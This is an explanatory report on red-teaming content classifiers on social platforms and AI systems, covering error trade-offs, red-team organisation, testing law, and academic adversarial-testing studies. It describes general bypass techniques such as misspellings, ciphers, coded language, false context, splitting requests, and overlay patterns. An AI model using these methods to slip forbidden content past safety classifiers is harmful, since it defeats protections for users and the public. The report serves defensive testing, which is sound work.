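# Red-teaming content classifiers, and the limits of manual review once a bypass is known

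## How content classifiers work, and what a bypass is

A content classifier is a model that scores a text, image or video by how likely it is to break a rule. Social platforms run classifiers on users' posts, and AI companies run them on what people type into a chatbot or image generator and on the system's replies. The rules cover hate speech, pornography, fraud and incitement, and AI companies also prohibit help with building weapons. Nobody could check all of this by hand, since Facebook and Instagram users produce hundreds of billions of items in a quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Classifier scores therefore decide most cases, and people who want to post forbidden content look for ways to keep its score low. A bypass is a repeatable way of presenting forbidden content so that the classifier lets it through. Companies use red teams, which are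 people or programs assigned to attack the system, to find bypasses before outsiders do.

### From a post to a decision

*Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom, draws on two years of discussions with six companies, including Facebook, YouTube and Reddit. When a user uploads an item, the platform usually starts by comparing it with a database of material it has already banned, using hashes, short strings of characters that work like fingerprints. Matching is fast and good at catching copies, but it can't detect new material. Facebook used it to automatically block 80% of 1.5 million re-uploads of the 2019 Christchurch mosque shooting video, according to The Markup's *How Automated Content Moderation Works (Even When It Doesn't)*.

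An item that matches nothing goes live, typically within seconds, and a classifier scores it shortly before or after. The score is usually a number between 0 and 1, often with a separate number for each of many categories. To act on the score, the platform has to pick a threshold above which it blocks the item or sends it to a human reviewer.

The social network Bluesky publishes its moderation decisions, so it is one of the few places where outsiders can see a moderation system at work. A commercial service scores images in about a hundred visual categories, and hand-written rules turn some of those scores into labels. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) read the rules in code that Bluesky released in 2024 and may have changed since. Under those rules, an image needs a self-harm score of at least 0.96 to get the self-harm label.

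Some systems have two thresholds. The software acts alone on items that score above the upper one, items that score below the lower one stay up without review, and people review those in between. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) works out where to set this middle range when reviewers can handle only a fixed number of items. If the only aim is to minimize mistakes, reviewers should read the items that score closest to 0.5, where the software is least sure.

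How much moderation software does alone depends heavily on the rule it is enforcing. Ofcom notes that Pinterest credited fully automated tools with 99% of its spam removals in late 2022 but only 3% of its self-harm removals. On Bluesky, the median pornographic post gets its label within seconds, while the median "rude" post gets its label after 8.4 days because a person applies it.

Reviewers mostly see what a classifier has flagged or a user has reported. If a bypass pushes an item's score below the lower threshold, the classifier doesn't flag it, and reviewers won't see it unless a user reports it.

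The last step is appeal. HateAid (2025), a German group that supports targets of online abuse, explains that the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to offer reporting channels, an internal complaint system and out-of-court dispute settlement. AI companies also hear appeals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, received about 52,000 appeals against account bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans. Appeals mostly correct wrongful removals, because users don't appeal when a platform fails to remove their own forbidden posts.

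### Two kinds of error, and why rarity makes them worse

A false negative is forbidden content that the classifier lets through, and a false positive is permitted content that it flags. False negatives lower recall, which is the share of forbidden items that the classifier flags. False positives lower precision, which is the share of flagged items that are forbidden.

A hypothetical platform receives 10 million posts a day, of which 10,000 (0.1%) break a rule and 9,990,000 are permitted. A classifier that catches 90% of the violating posts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the permitted ones would produce 9,000 correct flags and 49,950 wrong ones, so about five in every six flags would be mistakes. This happens because the base rate of violations is so low that even a small error rate on permitted posts produces more flags than the violating posts do.

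Suppose, again for illustration, that the platform lowers the threshold to catch half of the 1,000 posts it misses, and that this raises the share of permitted posts wrongly flagged from 0.5% to 2%.

| | Correct flags | Missed | Wrong flags | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 9,000 | 1,000 | 49,950 | 90% | 15.3% |
| Lower threshold | 9,500 | 500 | 199,800 | 95% | 4.5% |

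Each extra catch costs about 300 extra wrong flags. Either the platform removes all those permitted posts or its reviewers have to read them.

Real base rates are similar. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers annotate 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 and estimated that 0.29% were hateful. Harmful content can be even rarer in prompts to AI systems. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier, reports self-harm in 0.04% of sampled prompts and threatening hate in 0.017%.

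On the Twitter data, no threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. GPT-5.1, a general-purpose language model that OpenAI has since superseded, reached high recall only with very low precision. The scores were still useful for choosing which tweets to send to human reviewers. About half of the hateful tweets fell in the top 3.2% of scores, where roughly one tweet in 22 was hateful, compared with one in 345 overall. Deleting that slice automatically would remove about 21 other tweets for every hateful one.

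Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes the company's response, which included raising the confidence threshold for removal and switching off some automated systems. Mistakes in the United States fell by half. Meta's estimate of how much violating content users encounter stayed level for most rules, though on Facebook it rose slightly for bullying and from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% for violent and graphic material. Meta attributes part of that second rise to the effort to reduce mistakes. Meta measured these results itself, but they suggest that a higher threshold can reduce mistakes with only a modest increase in the violating content users see.

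The trade-off varies by classifier, and it is less severe for a better one. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits large language models with closing gaps in the enforcement of Facebook's nudity rules, and the prevalence of nudity there fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in half a year. The same report puts the precision of Meta's removals at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Precision measures only the share of removals that were correct, so it could be this high even if Meta missed nearly all violating content.

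Recall is much harder to measure, because someone has to review what the classifier passed. Singh and colleagues read 1,000 random Bluesky posts, judged 27 of them harmful, and found that Bluesky had labelled 6 of the 27, a recall of 22%. In a separate sample of labelled posts, precision was 84%. Twenty-seven posts is a small sample, but the gap between the two figures is too wide to be due to chance.

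An easier check uses only the misses a platform has already confirmed. At 95% recall, a platform misses 5 violating posts for every 95 it removes, so misses equal about 5.3% of removals. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) uses this ratio as a warning threshold. If confirmed misses exceed about 5.3% of removals, the platform's recall is below 95%, provided nearly all of its removals were correct. A lower ratio doesn't show that the platform meets the 95% target, because a platform that never looks for misses will confirm very few.

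### Why a lower threshold does not close a gap

A moderation gap is a kind of forbidden content that the classifier misses, whether or not anyone has exploited it. In the Bluesky audit, the auditors took 336 images that Bluesky had labelled automatically, found the most similar unlabelled image for each, and ran these lookalikes through a copy of the moderation software. They judged 36 to be harmful posts that the system had missed. In 22 of these, a relevant score was fairly close, between 0.55 and the threshold. In the other 14, no score that the rules used came near. The commercial service had scored those images highly in other categories for which nobody had written a rule.

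Lowering thresholds could catch the 22, but not the 14, and it would also flag every permitted image in the same range. Most of these seem to have been ordinary posts, whereas someone working on a deliberate bypass can keep changing the presentation until the score is as low as they like. Lowering the threshold in response would affect every user, and the people attempting the bypass could simply change the presentation again. It is usually better to change what the classifier recognises, by retraining it or adding a rule.

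Anthropic took a related approach with the classifiers that guard Claude against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first set a limit on refusals, then improved detection within it. In their early comparisons, they set thresholds so that the classifiers refused 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. To improve detection, they judged each answer together with the question that prompted it. They also used a classifier that uses little compute to screen everything and pass suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of traffic in one version, to a stronger one. The first classifier could flag exchanges more readily because a flag led to a second check instead of a refusal. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor.

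### Kinds of bypass

Some bypasses change how content looks while keeping its meaning clear to a person, for example by misspelling words, replacing letters with symbols, or covering part of an image. Markov and colleagues tested OpenAI's 2023 classifier with misspelled and spaced-out text and acknowledged that it was weak against such changes. Developers have since worked on the problem, and Anthropic now trains its input classifiers to block requests written in cipher.

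Other bypasses use ordinary words that the intended readers understand to mean something else. On social platforms this includes algospeak, coded language meant for a wide audience and hidden only from automatic moderation. On AI systems a user may ask the model to answer in metaphors or innocent substitute names. A classifier that checks only the answer then has very little evidence of the real meaning, so Anthropic's newer classifiers check the question as well.

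A bypass can also leave the content plain and supply a misleading context. Context rightly affects how a great deal of speech is judged, since a death threat in a novel is not a real threat. An attacker can exploit this by inventing a false context, or by splitting forbidden content into pieces that each look harmless in their surroundings. Cunningham and colleagues found attackers scattering a request through a long, innocuous document for the model to reassemble. Human reviewers have the same problem with split content. A former Facebook moderator told The Markup that if someone spelled out a slur across a series of image posts, a reviewer looking at one of them would not be able to tell.

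In practice, attackers combine these techniques, but disguise makes the answers less useful. Anthropic tested two attacks that combined splitting with disguised answers by giving Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and 49% under the other. Coded posts have a similar drawback, since readers who don't know the code can't understand them. The gap between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that a patient attacker can find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

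### Posts and prompts

A post is usually public within seconds. Strangers can share it, and some will report it. If the classifier misses it, the platform can still take it down, and the harm depends largely on how many people saw it before then.

Normally, the only person who sees an AI system's answer is the one who asked for it. The operator can intervene before that person sees anything. OpenAI says that a monitor for its ChatGPT Images 2.0 generator checks the request before generation and the finished picture before the user sees it. Anthropic's classifiers check text in batches while the model is still writing. If these checks fail, the user gets the dangerous answer immediately, and there is no bystander to report it. Deleting it from the company's servers does not remove the user's copy. Operators of AI systems therefore rely more on their own monitoring and on red teams to learn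 that a bypass exists.

### The life of a bypass

A bypass is often first used by someone experimenting, and it spreads as others copy it. The operator eventually discovers it through a report, an analyst or a red team, and blocks it. On a platform, a sweep should follow, which is a search through already published content for everything that used the bypass. Users often then change the method slightly, and the new variant goes through the same sequence.

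The exposure window is the time from the first use of a bypass until the operator blocks it. It is measured for each bypass method, not for each post. Thousands of posts may go up during one window, and they stay up after the bypass is blocked until the operator sweeps for them.

No public dataset seems to record exposure windows directly, but there is evidence on how long illegal posts stay up and how delays in removing them affect exposure. In *Delayed takedown of illegal content on social media makes moderation ineffective*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated the spread of illegal posts on a network built from Twitter data. Removal eliminated at least 95% of the exposure when the average delay was under nine hours, but only about 60% when it was around a day. Beyond about 46 days, removal did not change the amount of illegal content in circulation. Using records that platforms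 file under the Digital Services Act, they estimated that half of the illegal posts that platforms eventually removed were gone after 4 days on TikTok, 21 on Facebook and 198 on YouTube. Their curves fit the slowest removals poorly, and a fit aimed at those removals gave far longer times. Another group, writing for LSE, is more optimistic about late removal. In their model, removing an item after 24 hours could still prevent up to half of the harmful posts it would go on to generate.

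Most of the delay seems to come before anyone at the platform knows about the problem. Truong and colleagues point out that platforms report a median of under 24 hours between a notification and their response. A legal deadline that starts at notification therefore cannot shorten the longer delay before it. The same should be true of a bypass. If one circulates unnoticed for 20 days and takes a day to block, doubling the engineering team's speed shortens the window from 21 days to 20 and a half.

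Three questions remain. Which bypasses can testers find before anyone uses them, and how many are left for outsiders to discover? Once an operator knows about a bypass, how quickly can it deploy a working block, and how much of what already got through can human reviewers still find? Can testers anticipate coded language at all, when its users can always invent more?

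## How a red team for a content classifier is organised

In 2019, people who wanted to post nude pictures on Instagram found that a simple pattern over the skin fooled the nudity classifier used by its owner, Facebook (now Meta). According to The Hustle's *Facebook’s plan to crack down on porn*, users switched to other shapes and patterns after Facebook noticed, and the company turned to a group of investigators that it called the AI Red Team.

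The first pattern was a bypass, and the later ones were unseen variants of it. They all exploited the same moderation gap: the classifier did not reliably recognise skin through a pattern. A company that learns about new patterns only from its users will always be at least one behind, whereas its own testers can try the next twenty before anyone posts them.

The Hustle compares the team to the hackers companies hire to find security flaws, except that Facebook's team was looking for patterns of failure instead of a single bug. An engineer can often trace a security bug to faulty code and correct it. A classifier learns from examples, so there may be no faulty line to correct, and teaching it to recognise one altered image may do little to help it recognise the next. Besides nudity, the team had to consider posts that mixed several languages, which could confuse Facebook's hate-speech classifier,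 and deepfakes (realistic faked images or videos of people), which the company expected to take up most of the team's time.

*From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers To Break AI* (2023) dates the team to 2019 and reports that it ran "risk-a-thons", contests in which hackers tried to get hate speech, nudity, misinformation and deepfakes past the filters on Facebook and Instagram. A contest is a good way to collect many ideas in a few days. A large part of the case for a permanent team is that somebody still has to follow up on the repairs and check that they work after the contestants return to their jobs.

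### An exercise in six steps

Alexios Mantzarlis, who built Google's Content Adversarial Red Team, has published a beginner's guide to red-teaming consumer AI tools in the online publication Indicator. It has six steps: define the harms, build personas, create a prompt library, explore, turn the successful prompts into "failure archetypes", and run an optimised attack. The same order works for a classifier on a social platform, with posts in place of prompts.

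A rule such as "no help with fraud" is too vague to test, so the team first has to decide which answers count as failures. It might count a ready-to-send message in which the sender poses as a bank, but allow an explanation of how such messages work, because bank staff and worried relatives have good reasons to ask for one. Awkward cases come up at once, such as a message with the bank's name left blank. It is better to settle these before testing starts, because someone who has spent an afternoon getting an answer out of a chatbot will be inclined to count it as a failure.

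The team then creates personas, which are invented users with a goal and a set level of skill and patience. One might be an amateur who copies a method from a forum and gives up after five tries. Another might be a professional who works in two languages and can spend a week on the attempt. Without personas, testers tend to use the attacks that come naturally to people who work at technology companies. Personas also help the team rank gaps later, since far more people can exploit a gap that the amateur can reach than one that only the professional can.

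The prompt library is a stored set of test inputs. With five harms, three personas, four languages and six wordings of each combination, the team has 360 prompts. Each prompt must be labelled with the correct result. Some should be permitted requests, because otherwise a classifier that blocked everything would get a perfect score. The team can rerun the library on each new version of the classifier to see which results have changed.

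A library contains only what its writers thought of, so the team then explores beyond it. A tester might notice that the chatbot refuses a request in one language but half-answers it in another, and investigate. Mantzarlis advises testers to take brief, clear notes so they can reconstruct what they did. This is particularly important with chatbots, which can give different answers to the same prompt, because an engineer can do little with a hit that nobody can repeat. Testers on a live platform must also keep their test posts away from the public. Mantzarlis recommends making the posts visible only to the tester or, where that is impossible and the content is legal, deleting them immediately.

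Company staff have an advantage at this stage because they can see the classifier's scores. Suppose the threshold for blocking is 0.90 and a tester's rewording lowers a request's score from 0.99 to 0.91. The request would still be blocked, but an employee would know, as an outsider would not, that the rewording was worth developing further.

If exploration produces 30 hits, many will be the same trick in different words, so the team sorts them by what made the classifier fail. Perhaps 15 relied on mixed languages, 11 relied on a false context, and 4 fit neither group. Facebook's trouble with overlays shows why sorting is useful. Engineers who treat the overlay patterns as one archetype, rather than fixing each separately, can predict that untried patterns will also work and test some.

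In the last step, the team picks an archetype and tries to make it succeed as often as possible. If the 30 hits came from 1,000 attempts, the success rate during exploration was 3%, but that mostly reflects how the testers chose to spend their time. Suppose that after refinement the mixed-language method gets through in 45 of 100 attempts. This 45% attack success rate is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve, and is the number a repair has to bring down. The testers should also check that the resulting scam message would still fool somebody, since disguise can make an answer much less useful.

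### Who takes part

The engineers who built a classifier know a lot about its weaknesses, but they still hold the assumptions that produced those weaknesses. Most of the other people on a red team are there to make up for that. Policy staff decide whether a borderline item breaks the rule. Contractors provide time for repeated attempts, which matters when a method works only once in fifty tries.

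Language specialists can write the way real users write, including the mixed-language posts that Facebook's hate-speech classifier misclassified. An engineer who tests with machine-translated English will miss most of this usage. The team also needs subject experts where a layperson can't judge the result. If a chatbot produces a page of chemistry, only a chemist can tell whether the classifier let through dangerous instructions or convincing nonsense.

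Mantzarlis separates this kind of testing from security and privacy testing, which requires different skills and tools. A security tester might try to extract users' data from a system, while a safety tester checks whether an ordinary user could get help from it with a scam or a fake nude. The two overlap, but a company that hires only security specialists may end up with a chatbot that is secure against attacks but still writes effective scam messages.

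Some companies also bring in large numbers of outsiders. In July 2023, Meta took on 350 red teamers, including external experts, and the hacker conference DEF CON hosted a large public exercise on AI systems that year. Others, including Anthropic, pay bounties to people who report a bypass. Bounty hunters try things that staff wouldn't think of, and the company pays only for results. But a stranger then knows a working bypass before the company has blocked it, so the bounty terms have to cover who may see the details and for how long.

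Outsiders need permission too. Mantzarlis warns that people who test a tool without its developer's knowledge may lose their accounts. To the operator, a tester who sends hundreds of scam requests looks like a scammer.

### When to test

The best time to find a gap is before launch, because no user has found it yet. For a model that anyone can download, this may also be the developer's last real chance, since nobody can recall copies that people run on their own computers. The British government's AI Security Institute expects offenders to keep trying to misuse such models after release. Its *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* concludes that checks before release cannot fully prevent misuse.

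A policy change is another reason to test. If the operator of the hypothetical chatbot decides to allow fraud-awareness training, some of the "correct" results in its prompt library become wrong. Changing the threshold has a similar effect, even if the policy stays the same. After Meta raised its threshold for automatic removal in early 2025, any earlier test in which the classifier had barely caught something was out of date.

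Users also change their behaviour when the company has changed nothing, so there is reason to test continuously. In the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), which explains to Parliament why ministers wanted new powers over testing, the Home Office calls continuous testing critical to reducing the risk that AI models produce illegal imagery. People need not attack the system every day. Software can run the prompt library on each new version at little cost, which leaves the testers free to explore new attacks.

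### What happens to a finding

A red team usually has more findings than the engineers can handle at once, so someone has to rank them.

| Finding | Harm | Skill needed | Attack success rate | Already in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Chatbot gives instructions for a dangerous chemical | Extreme | Expert | 2% | No sign of it |
| B. Chatbot writes scam messages in mixed languages | Serious | Almost none | 45% | Yes |
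| C. Platform misses mild insults with altered spelling | Minor | Almost none | 80% | Yes |

Ranking by success rate would put C first, which is wrong. Multiplying scores out of five for harm and ease isn't much better, because A would get 5 × 1 and C would get 1 × 5, and they shouldn't tie. It makes more sense to handle extreme harms separately, whatever their success rate, and rank the other findings by how much damage they are likely to do before the next round of repairs.

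The 2% for finding A also understates the risk from repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. An operator can reduce that chance by suspending accounts that keep getting blocked, so the ranking should take into account whether anyone is watching for repeated blocked requests.

Each finding then needs a named owner who can change the thing that failed. This isn't always the person in charge of the classifier. Some of the harmful images that Bluesky missed needed a new rule, so sending them to the engineers who train the classifier would have wasted their time. A finding sent to a whole department, without a named owner or a deadline, is likely to go unfixed.

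When the owner reports a repair, the red team tests again. It needs to repeat the original attempt, but this is a weak check because the engineers probably used that example to make the repair. A tester who has not seen the engineers' examples should therefore write some new variants. If Facebook's testers had retried only the pattern that users started with, they could have declared the problem solved just as users were moving on to the next pattern.

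The retest should also include permitted content that resembles the bypass, such as photographs of people in patterned clothes. A repair that blocks those photographs replaces false negatives with false positives. Once a repair passes, the team adds the test items to the library so that it will notice if a later version reintroduces the gap.

### Material that testers may not create

Testing some rules this way would itself be a crime. British law prohibits creating or possessing child sexual abuse imagery for any purpose, including images made with AI. A developer could not lawfully prompt an image generator to find out whether it could produce such material. According to AISI, most companies have had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods". For example, a tester might check whether the model can be made to break its rules on legal adult material, and guess from the result whether it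 could also produce the illegal material.

Mantzarlis applies the same caution to fake nudes. Creating one of an identifiable person without consent is a crime in some jurisdictions, so the guide tells testers to use synthetic images or pictures of objects to check whether a tool can make fake nudes. This workaround is sensible, but a classifier may treat a real person's photograph differently from a synthetic one.

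Since 29 June 2026, the United Kingdom's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has allowed ministers to create a legal defence for people they authorise to test technology. The defence can cover many offences, including those on child abuse imagery, extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. An earlier version of the bill covered only tests of tools that generate child abuse imagery.

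The power protects no one until ministers make regulations and then authorise particular organisations. To make the regulations, they have to consult the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities where the rules touch on devolved matters, and win Parliament's approval. They seem not to have made any by early December 2026, and until they do, a company that runs these tests takes the same legal risk as before.

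Under the planned scheme, ministers intend to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks child abuse imagery online, as testers, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. AISI expects the number of authorised organisations to be small. The regulations can set conditions for testers, charge them fees and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. The Home Office wanted the option of creating this offence because an authorised tester who ignores the safety conditions could do serious harm.

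The scheme allows testing but does not require it. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that when ministers announced the scheme in November 2025, some campaigners argued that more was needed.

The Act also defines testing narrowly, as finding out whether a technology was made for creating prohibited material or could be used to create it. That covers an image generator and its built-in filters, but it does not clearly cover a social platform that wants to know whether its upload classifier would recognise a new kind of abuse image, because the classifier doesn't create anything. Unless the regulations cover that case, such a platform will probably have to keep testing with substitutes.

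The same Act makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a model adapted to produce child abuse imagery, with a maximum sentence of five years, although this part had not come into force in the latest published text. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that the offence is aimed at offenders who adapt models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. A researcher who downloads such a model to study it could still be at risk, and the testing defence is meant to let authorised organisations carry out this work.

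The United States seems to have no federal equivalent. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that some states, such as Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their possession laws, but a state exemption does not protect testers from stricter federal law. Legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn told the publication that red-teamers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while their adversaries do not. She wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor that would protect companies from prosecution for such tests.

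A bipartisan Senate bill addresses a related problem, child sexual abuse material in training data. It would give legal protection to companies that follow new guidelines on such material, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training*. That would be useful, but a model can sometimes produce material that was never in its training data, and a company can only find out whether its own model does so by testing it.

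### Where the law requires testing

The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for highly capable models whose failures could do large-scale harm. Developers must also document the tests, which are meant to reduce the risks as well as identify them. The requirement covers the models behind the best-known chatbots, but not a social platform's nudity classifier, which isn't a general-purpose model, and presumably not most small image generators.

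In the United States, by contrast, the Trump administration rolled back an executive order from President Biden that made companies disclose red-teaming results. Federal law therefore doesn't require American developers to test for the most serious kind of illegal imagery, and they may commit a crime if they try.

### The strain on testers

Moderators see terrible things that other people have made, while a red-teamer has to think like the people who make them, write a request, and reword it until it works. Each success puts more of this material on the red-teamer's screen, so people who do the job well see more of it than those who do it badly, which gives them an incentive to do worse.

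AISI and the Home Office plan to consult outside experts on the conditions for authorised testing. AISI says the safeguards should protect researchers' wellbeing, prevent leaks and set clear limits on what testers do. The details are still to come, but some measures are fairly obvious. A team can stop as soon as it has shown that a capability exists, since it rarely learns more from generating further images. It can also blur images by default, let people decline a subject without giving a reason, and use software to repeat tests that a person has already done.

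Contractors and bounty hunters are harder to look after than staff because they may work alone at home, and a bounty that pays only for successful attempts encourages them to keep going. A company that relies on them for its most disturbing subjects should offer them the same support it offers staff, and should probably pay them for their time as well as their results.

### Testing without repair

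One criticism of red-teaming is that it changes little if nobody has time to fix what it finds, and simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a team reports 12 gaps a month and the engineers can close 4. After a year, 96 gaps are still open. If the company doubles the number of testers and findings double too, 240 gaps are open after a year, because the engineers have still closed only 48. The company then also has a list of 240 working bypasses, which would be very useful to an attacker who obtained it.

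Doubling the testers has some benefit in this example because the engineers can pick the worst 48 gaps out of 288 instead of 144. That benefit depends entirely on ranking the gaps well, and it shrinks as the list grows.

Repair depends on testing. The Home Office points out that developers who can't test their safeguards can't tell when those safeguards fail or whether a repair has worked. Facebook's engineers had the resources to respond to the first overlays, but users got round the response by changing the pattern. More engineers would not have helped much unless someone had also tried other patterns on the repaired classifier.

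Still, the critics are right that a company with a long list of open findings should hire engineers before more testers. It should also set aside the engineers' time before an exercise begins. Alongside the new British powers, AISI and the child-safety organisation Thorn have published a protocol to guide developers and platforms on what to do with test results. They encourage companies to adopt it, but those that do will still have to find the engineers.

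## Finding failures: human attack rounds, test suites and automated generation

A red team needs a steady supply of content that the classifier gets wrong. It can pay people to write some, run a fixed set of existing test cases, or use software to generate new ones. Academic researchers have tried all three methods, mostly on hate-speech classifiers, and have published far more detail about their testing than platforms have.

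### Human attack rounds

In an attack round, people write text they hope the classifier will misclassify, and they see its output after each attempt. Engineers then retrain the classifier on that text, and the next round targets the new version.

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, ran four rounds of attacks against a hate-speech classifier that they had first trained on 11 public datasets. Their 20 trained annotators wrote about 10,000 entries per round, including hateful text meant to pass as harmless and harmless text meant to get flagged.

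| Round | Annotators' instructions | Entries the classifier got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use their own ideas | 54.7% |
| 2 | Work from a list of known weaknesses | 34.3% |
| 3 | Adapt hateful content they found online | 27.8% |
| 4 | The same, with one target group per annotator | 27.7% |

From the second round on, half of the entries were contrasts. An annotator took an existing entry and changed as little as possible to reverse the correct label, for example by aiming an insult at the local council instead of an ethnic group. A classifier trained on both versions can't do well just by spotting suspicious words.

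These error rates probably understate how much the classifier improved, because the annotators also got better at their job. For a fairer comparison, Vidgen and colleagues set aside a tenth of each round's entries and tested every version on the same ones. They scored each version by its F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and reaches 100 only if both are perfect. On test entries from the last round, the four versions scored 61, 61, 75 and 76.

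Nearly all the improvement on that test came when the researchers added the second round's data. The first round's data had raised the score from 45 to 90 against first-round attacks and from 54 to 66 against second-round attacks, but it brought no gain against attacks from the last two rounds. A company that had stopped after one round and retested with similar attacks would have seen a large improvement, without knowing that its classifier was no better against text adapted from real hateful content.

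A classifier partly learns the habits of particular annotators in these rounds. When Vidgen and colleagues tested theirs on text by people whose work was not in the training data, its performance dropped substantially. They also had to ban templates, because annotators were reusing one sentence and changing only the name of the group. Hiring more annotators would help, but they need expert training and close attention to their welfare, so teams tend to stay small.

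The attacks also succeeded more often with some kinds of hate than others. In the last three rounds, the classifier misclassified 18% of threats, 46% of entries that expressed hostility indirectly and 55% of those that praised hateful people or events.

### What four rounds of text left open

In *HATEMOJI*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) continued the experiment with a classifier trained on the data from all four rounds, but required every new entry to contain an emoji. The error rate rose by 35 percentage points to over 60%, higher than in the first round. The classifier's F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.85 on text and 0.49 on entries with emoji. Training on some 40,000 entries had made it much harder to fool with words, but had left a large gap in moderating emoji, which nobody had asked the annotators to look for.

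One round of retraining, with only about 2,000 emoji entries, narrowed the gap. The error rate fell by 24 points and the F1 on emoji rose to 0.77, while the score on plain text barely changed. Two further rounds added almost nothing. Part of the reason may be that annotators ran out of ideas and started writing entries that were unrealistic or too easy, which Kirk and colleagues warn can happen.

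This is a reason for a red team on a fixed budget to run short rounds on many kinds of content. The first 2,000 examples of a new kind seem far more useful than the next 4,000 of the same kind. This result doesn't help the team with the harder problem of deciding which kinds to try.

### Measuring an attacker's time

An error rate depends partly on how many weak attempts people submit. The time it takes to find one failure is closer to what a real attacker cares about. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured this time at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. A language model proposed the next sentence of a story, and their classifier rejected it if it introduced an injury to any character.

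Researchers attacked the classifier in three ways and retrained it after each. Contractors first wrote examples by hand to fool it. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, then paraphrased the examples that had worked. Finally, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements to lower it.

| Average time to find one failure | Original classifier | After all the retraining |
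|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Retraining roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, both by hand and with the tool. In a seven-hour day, a contractor working by hand would find about 21 failures in the original classifier, at 20 minutes each, and 9 or 10 in the retrained one, at 44 minutes each. With the tool, a contractor needed only 26 minutes to beat the retrained classifier, so the tool cancelled most of the gain from retraining. These times are rough, and the true average behind the 44 minutes could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 67.

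Ordinary testing would have missed the improvement. Ziegler and colleagues ran every version of the classifier on about 100,000 story excerpts that nobody had tried to disguise, of which 2,447 contained an injury. Each version let through two or three of the excerpts with injuries, whether or not it had been through any attack rounds.

That number is impressively low, but it came from a very strict threshold, at which the classifier also rejected about a quarter of the harmless excerpts. Redwood could accept this because the language model could write another sentence, but a platform can't ask its users to rewrite harmless posts. On the hypothetical platform with 10 million posts a day, a 25% false positive rate would mean about 2.5 million wrong flags daily.

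The results also depended on who was attacking. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied attackers for the project, reports that the best had a background in creative writing, some understanding of machine learning and a lot of patience. Basic tricks such as euphemisms and double negatives failed, at least at first. The contractors' successful attacks tended to be borderline cases in which a reader had to infer the injury. When the researchers used the same tool, they found failures in which the injury was direct.

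This probably reflects incentives as well as skill. A contractor who has to lower the score while keeping some injury in the text will find it easiest to make the injury faint. Retraining on thousands of faint injuries may then do little about the blatant ones, which matter more. A red team that wants to find severe failures should reward severity, and it should not treat 26 minutes as the time a determined expert would need.

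### Test suites that isolate one ability

A test suite is a fixed set of cases with known correct answers, like a red team's prompt library. Researchers have published suites that any developer can run, so engineers can also use them to compare classifiers.

The simplest test suite is a random sample of labelled posts, but an overall accuracy of 80% doesn't tell an engineer what to fix. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) instead has 29 tests for hate-speech classifiers, each of which checks one ability. One test contains hate phrased as a question, another contains hate with letters missing, and another contains slurs. The tests keep these features separate as far as possible. For example, the cases with slurs contain no other swearing, so if a classifier fails them, engineers know to start with how it handles slurs.

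Eleven of the tests contain permitted text that looks like hate. Röttger and colleagues made each of these cases by changing a hateful one as little as possible. For example, they changed "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants". A classifier that flags both is probably reacting to the word "immigrants".

To decide what to test, the researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate, and listed 59 abilities. They dropped those that needed images or a surrounding conversation, and those where people disagree about the right answer, such as hateful jokes. They then wrote sentences with a blank for the target and filled it with each of seven groups, so that every group appeared equally often. Five annotators labelled each case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed that case and all others from the same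 template. That left 3,728 cases, most of them very short.

The results for four classifiers, from December 2020 and January 2021, are dated, but they show what this kind of test can find. Perspective, a widely used classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, was right on 90% of the hateful cases but only 48% of the permitted ones. It was right on under 4% of sentences that rejected hate by negating it, such as a statement that no member of a group deserves to die, and on 16% of those that quoted a hateful remark to condemn it. A platform that relied on Perspective would have flagged many people arguing against hate.

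SiftNinja, another commercial product, had the opposite problem. It classified 87% of permitted cases correctly but only 9% of hateful ones. It would have scored well above Perspective on a suite containing only permitted text.

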